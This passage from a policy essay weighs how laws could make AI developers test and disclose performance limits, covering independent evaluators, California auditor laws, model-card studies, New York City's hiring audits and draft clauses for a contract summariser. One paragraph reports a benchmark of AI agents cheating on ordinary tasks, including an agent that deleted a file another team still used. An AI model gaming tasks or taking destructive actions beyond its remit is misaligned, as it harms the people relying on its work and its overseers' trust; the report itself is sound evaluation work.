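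Some evaluators have set rules for themselves. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, discloses its funding in every public report and accepts no funding that depends on the results. It also states publicly when it had too little access to judge a model properly. These rules don't stop a developer from deciding not to invite SecureBio back.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these leave large gaps because they overlook past consulting and pending job offers, and let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who is judging his sister's company when she offers him a job at four times his salary. The example is exaggerated, but his point about future access also applies to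 ordinary auditors, because disclosing their interests doesn't remove the fear of losing the next contract.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own systems or choose who does. For the summariser, such a body could collect a fee from every company that sells legal AI and assign the auditors itself. The company would still pay, but it could not reward an auditor for a favourable report. Somebody would then have to supervise the auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) raises this problem about a White House agreement with AI companies. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it stands to gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

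### Registered auditors and "trust but verify"

California has started to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Assembly Bill 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

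The June version of SB 813 called for a minimum standard, which would test whether a system complied with state law, and an advanced standard, which would also cover the system's reliability and robustness in operation. The advanced standard could include the tests that the summariser needs. Under the bill, the state could suspend auditors for conflicts of interest or for misrepresenting their findings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

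However, neither law requires the company to have an audit. The California Assembly said so explicitly in its analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405. That version also let auditors choose their methods. The final laws cover assessments of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. No California law requires the summariser company to state an error rate, so an audit of that rate would probably fall outside the register.

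*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach to companies' claims. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a guide to applying this approach, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government can verify their claims. Singer and colleagues consider this a way to gather evidence before lawmakers settle on stricter rules. They also conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

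For operational limits, it would make sense for a state to first require companies to publish test results, then audit a random sample of those companies each year. Even a small chance of an audit would give the summariser company a reason to keep its logs. But the state would need enough qualified people, and they are in demand. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

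### Continuous testing from outside

An evaluator can also test products repeatedly without the developer's invitation. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on its safety tests. The company writes the tests, runs them on new releases and publishes every result. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. The tracker opened with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

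*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Buyers can compare these figures because one company measured them all in the same way, which is rarely true of figures from developers' own documents.

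The tracker does not measure performance limits, and its coverage varies by model, with 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises evaluations to frontier developers, with findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Gray Swan and leading AI labs jointly offered prizes in October for people who could break models' safeguards, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. The company has an independence policy and publishes its methods, but outsiders can't repeat tests it keeps secret.

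A similar tracker for contract summaries could run a private set of contracts through every product each month. It would probably catch an unannounced update that doubled the error rate, and customers would find out without relying on the company. Each run would send the contracts to the companies, so the tracker's operators would have to keep finding new ones of similar difficulty.

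## Whether a mandate would work in practice

Developers who can choose what to document tend to describe how they built a model and say little about how well it works. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models. The cards date from October 2022, before most of today's developers had released a product, but a sample this large shows the pattern more clearly than a small one could.

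| Section of the card | All cards that include it | Cards of the 100 most popular models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Only 27% of the evaluation sections reported results, so about one card in 25 had an evaluation section with results. The researchers searched for sections by keyword and may have missed some with unusual headings. More recently, *AI Transparency Atlas* found that cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

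### What companies disclose

Large companies publish far more test results than the average Hugging Face user, but outsiders can rarely check them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Twelve published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests, and no company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. The index counts limitations as a kind of risk, and only four companies both tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

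The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Changes to the questions may explain part of the fall, since 55 of the 100 were new and many of the others were stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which suggests that most companies could disclose much more than they do. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, although one company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for such firms.

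A standard form does not solve the problem if companies can answer it however they like. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined a form with 23 open questions that American cities and counties send to companies selling them AI. Of 39 completed forms, 16 got the top mark for explaining the product's purpose and the limits of its appropriate use. But 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 named a metric without giving a number. When asked about conditions in which its product performs poorly, one company wrote that results "totally depend on the use case".

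Companies told the researchers that they saw the form partly as advertising, because the cities publish the answers in a searchable list. Some reported how much time their product saves, which a buyer would want to know, but a city can't work out an error rate from that. These companies had chosen to work with a group that promotes responsible AI, so they may be more open than most.

### New York City's hiring audits

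New York City has tried compulsory disclosure. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly independent audit, post the results online and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool recommends 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that often raises suspicion of discrimination in American employment cases. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and, like a duty to document limits, only requires employers to publish the figure.

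For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after New York City's law on automated hiring tools took effect. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use.

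Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them. The largest possible fine was $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. The city also relied on complaints from applicants, who had little chance of knowing that an audit was missing.

New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 remained weak for at least two years. For the period from July 2023 to June 2025, the State Comptroller found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found hardly any, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city agreed to adopt most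 of the Comptroller's recommendations. The responsible department also has more money and staff, and WilmerHale expects it to enforce the law more aggressively (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

New York's experience is therefore poor evidence against disclosure itself, because companies there decide whether the law applies to them and are rarely checked. In the EU, by contrast, developers published many more summaries of their training data as the date for fines approached.

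### What documentation costs

Published estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act are high. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites one estimate of up to 17% of an AI system's total cost and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. These figures cover everything the Act requires, including human oversight and data management, so documentation alone should cost less. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act.

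Documenting a model can take little time when the facts are available. Liang and colleagues added model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was roughly 600 words long. Downloads rose moderately afterwards, so good documentation may attract users. But 40 minutes leaves no time for new tests, the part of documenting limits that takes the most effort.

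Suppose the contract-summariser company tests its program on 300 contracts at each of three lengths. If a lawyer needs half an hour to check each summary, checking all 900 takes 450 hours and, at $100 an hour, costs $45,000. Testing scanned or Polish contracts would add to that cost.

*TechOps* presents a set of documentation templates for the AI Act and reports interviews about using them with 15 people, mostly engineers and researchers in industry. Eight worried about entering the same information in several templates, so the application template now marks the parts that come from the data and model templates. Seven thought that templates covering a system's whole life would overwhelm somebody working on one part of it. Developers said they would mostly record what their software could log automatically while they worked, and many did not know what the Act required them to document. *TechOps*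 acknowledges that such thorough documentation takes a lot of time and may be hard to keep up.

One of their examples shows how documentation can tell a developer where a model is weaker, how much that matters and what to test next. An online clothing shop used a model that outlines customers' bodies in photographs to help recommend sizes. The documentation reports that the model did worse on some body shapes, but that its average error on even the worst of them was smaller than a trained person's usual error with a tape measure. It also suggests testing the whole recommendation system, because small errors can grow as they pass through it.

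### Unknown limits and other companies' choices

No developer can list every way its product might fail. One person interviewed about the templates made a similar point about misuse, which developers find hard to predict. A law that punished developers for every undocumented limit would be unfair, and companies would respond by listing every failure they could imagine.

That doesn't explain the forms that named a metric without giving a number. The companies that filled them in either left out their results or had never measured performance. A law can deal with both cases by requiring certain tests and a list of the main conditions the developer has not tested. The summariser company can write "not tested on Polish contracts" without any foresight.

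A stronger objection, which companies raised with Kuehnert and colleagues, is that performance varies with the customer's data, instructions and setting. This objection is reasonable, since Epic's first sepsis model did much better at some hospitals than at others. Many of the companies also build on another company's model and can't see how its developer trained it.

But a developer can report how much results varied between the places where it tested the product. It can also report results for its own part of the product and leave the rest to the companies that control it. Some companies in the study suggested ready-made entries for common models, since so many products rely on the same few. Each model's developer could then write its entry once.

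New York City's law regulates employers, but most of them rent their tools from companies that hold the model and its training data. A law that bound only the last company in the chain would have the same weakness.

### Documents that go out of date

Marino and Lane argue that people can't check compliance fast enough, because a system may have changed by the time they finish. They propose two kinds of software, an "Inspector" that keeps checking a system against the law and a "Mechanic" that repairs whatever fails.

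An Inspector would help document limits by running the same contracts again whenever the summariser company changed its program and reporting any change in the error rate. The company would first have to show that the Inspector finds roughly the same errors as its lawyers. The Inspector would also depend on accurate information about models from other companies, and Marino and Lane describe verifying such information remotely as an open problem.

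An old test result remains true of the version the company tested, but a customer may read it as a description of a newer one. *TechOps* therefore treats each version of a document as a permanent record of one moment and uses a new one for the next version of the system.

A mandate would work only if customers know which version of a model they have. All 13 companies in the transparency index published a log of changes, but six had not published a policy on how they number and retire versions. Requiring such a policy would add little burden and would make every other reported figure easier to use.

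### Lawsuits and attackers

A company that writes down a weakness gives its opponents evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest this is one reason companies publish less about risks than about abilities, which help sell the product. An employer that posted a ratio of 0.7 obeyed New York City's law but also gave rejected applicants an argument for a discrimination case under federal law. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal rule protected employers from this.

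Lawmakers could protect companies that document their programs' limits. The RISE Act would give developers immunity from certain lawsuits in exchange for documentation, but a narrower rule would be enough for many companies. For example, courts could refuse to treat an accurate, published error rate as proof of negligence by itself. Customers could still sue if a company hid the error rate or exaggerated the program's accuracy. A company would then be safer publishing an accurate error rate of 9% than not publishing one.

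The concern that disclosure would help attackers is more convincing for some limits than for others. If a bank published the exact wording that gets past its fraud filter, criminals would use it. But learning that a program misses more termination clauses in long contracts would help an attacker little. Companies can also describe sensitive matters in general terms. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they protect their models from theft. These included Anthropic and Google, which had given security as a reason for withholding other information.

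### Boilerplate

Popular models are more likely to have a section on limitations, but much of it may be legal caution. Among the 100 most popular models in the study by Liang and colleagues, 89% of those sections included a disclaimer, typically that the model was not for commercial or medical use. The disclaimer may protect the developer, but a hospital can't learn from it how often the model is wrong. Developers also commonly copy other models' documentation. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), which collected cards for the 10,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, found most of them incomplete and some barely changed from other cards.

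A law would have to require developers to report a figure and describe the test that produced it, because a lawyer who wants to avoid trouble will prefer "outputs may contain errors" to any number. One company in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". This is better than a disclaimer, but a city would also need to know what the questions were, how many were asked and who marked the answers.

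### Small and open-source developers

The $45,000 test would be a minor expense for Google. For a start-up with 12 customers who each pay $20,000 a year, it would cost nearly a fifth of annual revenue. If the start-up had to repeat the test after every update, it might release fewer improvements or give up the product. The *TechOps* interviews also suggest that small firms are less prepared. Participants from banking and finance knew they would need documentation early, while those in start-ups were less aware of it.

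A regulator could reduce the cost by maintaining shared sets of contracts already marked by lawyers, so that companies would not have to collect their own. It could also accept smaller samples from small firms. Testing 100 contracts at each length would cost $15,000. The results would be much less precise, but buyers could see the sample size and judge for themselves.

Open-source developers need different treatment. The Hugging Face cards came from more than 6,000 accounts, and many of the people behind them presumably earned nothing from their models. Making students pay for lawyers would mostly discourage them from sharing their work. The law could instead place the duty to test on whoever sells a product built on the model, and require the student only to state what they had tested, if anything.

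### Choices that decide the outcome

Legislators would have to settle seven points, and a weak answer to any of them could undermine the rest.

Whether New York's law applies depends on how heavily an employer weighs a score, which outsiders can't see. A better trigger would be something visible, such as selling a product that summarises contracts. A mandate could also require any company that considers itself exempt to file a short statement explaining why. If a company filed neither test results nor a statement, the regulator would know it had broken the law.

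If companies choose their own metrics, they will tend to choose flattering ones. The summariser company, for example, could count only wrong sums and dates. Fixed metrics make products comparable, as New York's ratio does for hiring tools, but they suit unusual products badly, and companies will tune their programs to score well on them. A law could fix a few metrics for each type of product and let developers add others.

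Developers could document performance limits as a range, such as "reliable up to 70,000 tokens", or as a curve showing results at several lengths. A range is easy to apply, and software can enforce it. A curve lets each buyer set its own limit, but each extra length takes another 150 hours of checking. For a factory camera that has to stop when conditions change, the developer would need to provide both.

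A rule that requires retesting on fixed dates is simple to enforce, but those dates have no connection to when a product changes. The law could instead require a new test whenever the developer changes the model, the instructions or the host. To keep this affordable, the developer could first run a small automatic check and repeat the full test only if the results changed by more than a set amount.

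**Public or confidential filing.** Public documents help buyers but make companies cautious about what they disclose. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". A city official said a vendor had been willing to give an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it. A mandate could make test results public but require companies to send the test contracts and anything useful to attackers only to the regulator.

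The choice between requiring testing and requiring only disclosure probably matters most. If companies have to disclose only what they know, they benefit from not finding out their systems' limits. *Null Compliance* describes this as deliberate ignorance, a familiar problem in environmental and public health regulation. Requiring basic tests removes much of the benefit, though companies could still avoid running any others.

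**Penalties.** If a company has a 2% chance of being caught in a given year, New York's maximum fine of $547,500 has an expected cost of about $11,000, so the summariser company would save money by skipping the $45,000 test. The law would need more inspections or larger fines. It should also punish a missing result at least as severely as a false one, or a cautious company will publish nothing. Companies that make honest mistakes need some protection, because repeating a test will rarely give exactly the same error rate.

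### Two drafts of one clause

Suppose a legislature is considering two versions of a clause on contract summarisers. A disclosure draft might read:

> A developer shall inform customers of any known material limitations of its system and shall update this information where appropriate.

A testing draft might read:

> A developer shall test its system on at least 300 contracts at each of 10,000, 50,000 and 150,000 tokens, and publish the number of summaries with a material error, as defined in the annex. It shall list any language or document format named in the annex that it has not tested. It shall publish new results within 30 days of changing the underlying model. The penalty for failing to publish a result shall be the same as for publishing one the developer knows to be false.

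The summariser company could comply with either, but its customers would learn very different things.

| | Disclosure draft | Testing draft |
|---|---|---|
| Long contracts | "Accuracy may decline on very long contracts" | Errors in 6, 12 and 27 of 300 summaries at the three lengths |
| Polish contracts | Nothing, because the company has never tested any | "Not tested" |
| A switch to a new model | Nothing, unless the company notices a problem | New results within 30 days |
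| Cost to the company | An hour or two of a lawyer's time | About $45,000 for each full test |
| Evidence of a violation | Proof that the company knew of a limit and hid it | A missing result, or test records that contradict a published one |

A law firm with a 90,000-token contract can use the testing draft's figures to estimate an error rate of about 6%, assuming errors rise steadily between 50,000 and 150,000 tokens. It might then have a lawyer read the termination and payment clauses in full. If the company later moves to a cheaper model and errors at 150,000 tokens rise from 27 to 45 in 300, the firm will find out within a month under the testing draft, but under the disclosure draft it might not find out until a client misses a deadline.

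Under the testing draft, the company could tune its program to the three lengths in the clause and let it get worse at other lengths, such as 100,000 tokens, so the regulator should vary the lengths or keep some of them secret. A developer of legal software for Poland would have to test English contracts unless the annex let it substitute contracts from its own market. Somebody would also have to write a similar clause for refund agents, hiring tools and every other product the law covered, and revise it as the products changed.

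General chat assistants are the hardest products for a mandate to cover. A clause that covered only products sold as contract summarisers would miss them. If it covered anything able to summarise a contract, an assistant's developer would by the same logic have to test it on recipes, tax forms and school essays too. A workable compromise would require the developer to publish how the assistant's performance on a few general tasks varies with input length and language, and to add the contract test only once it marketed the assistant to lawyers.
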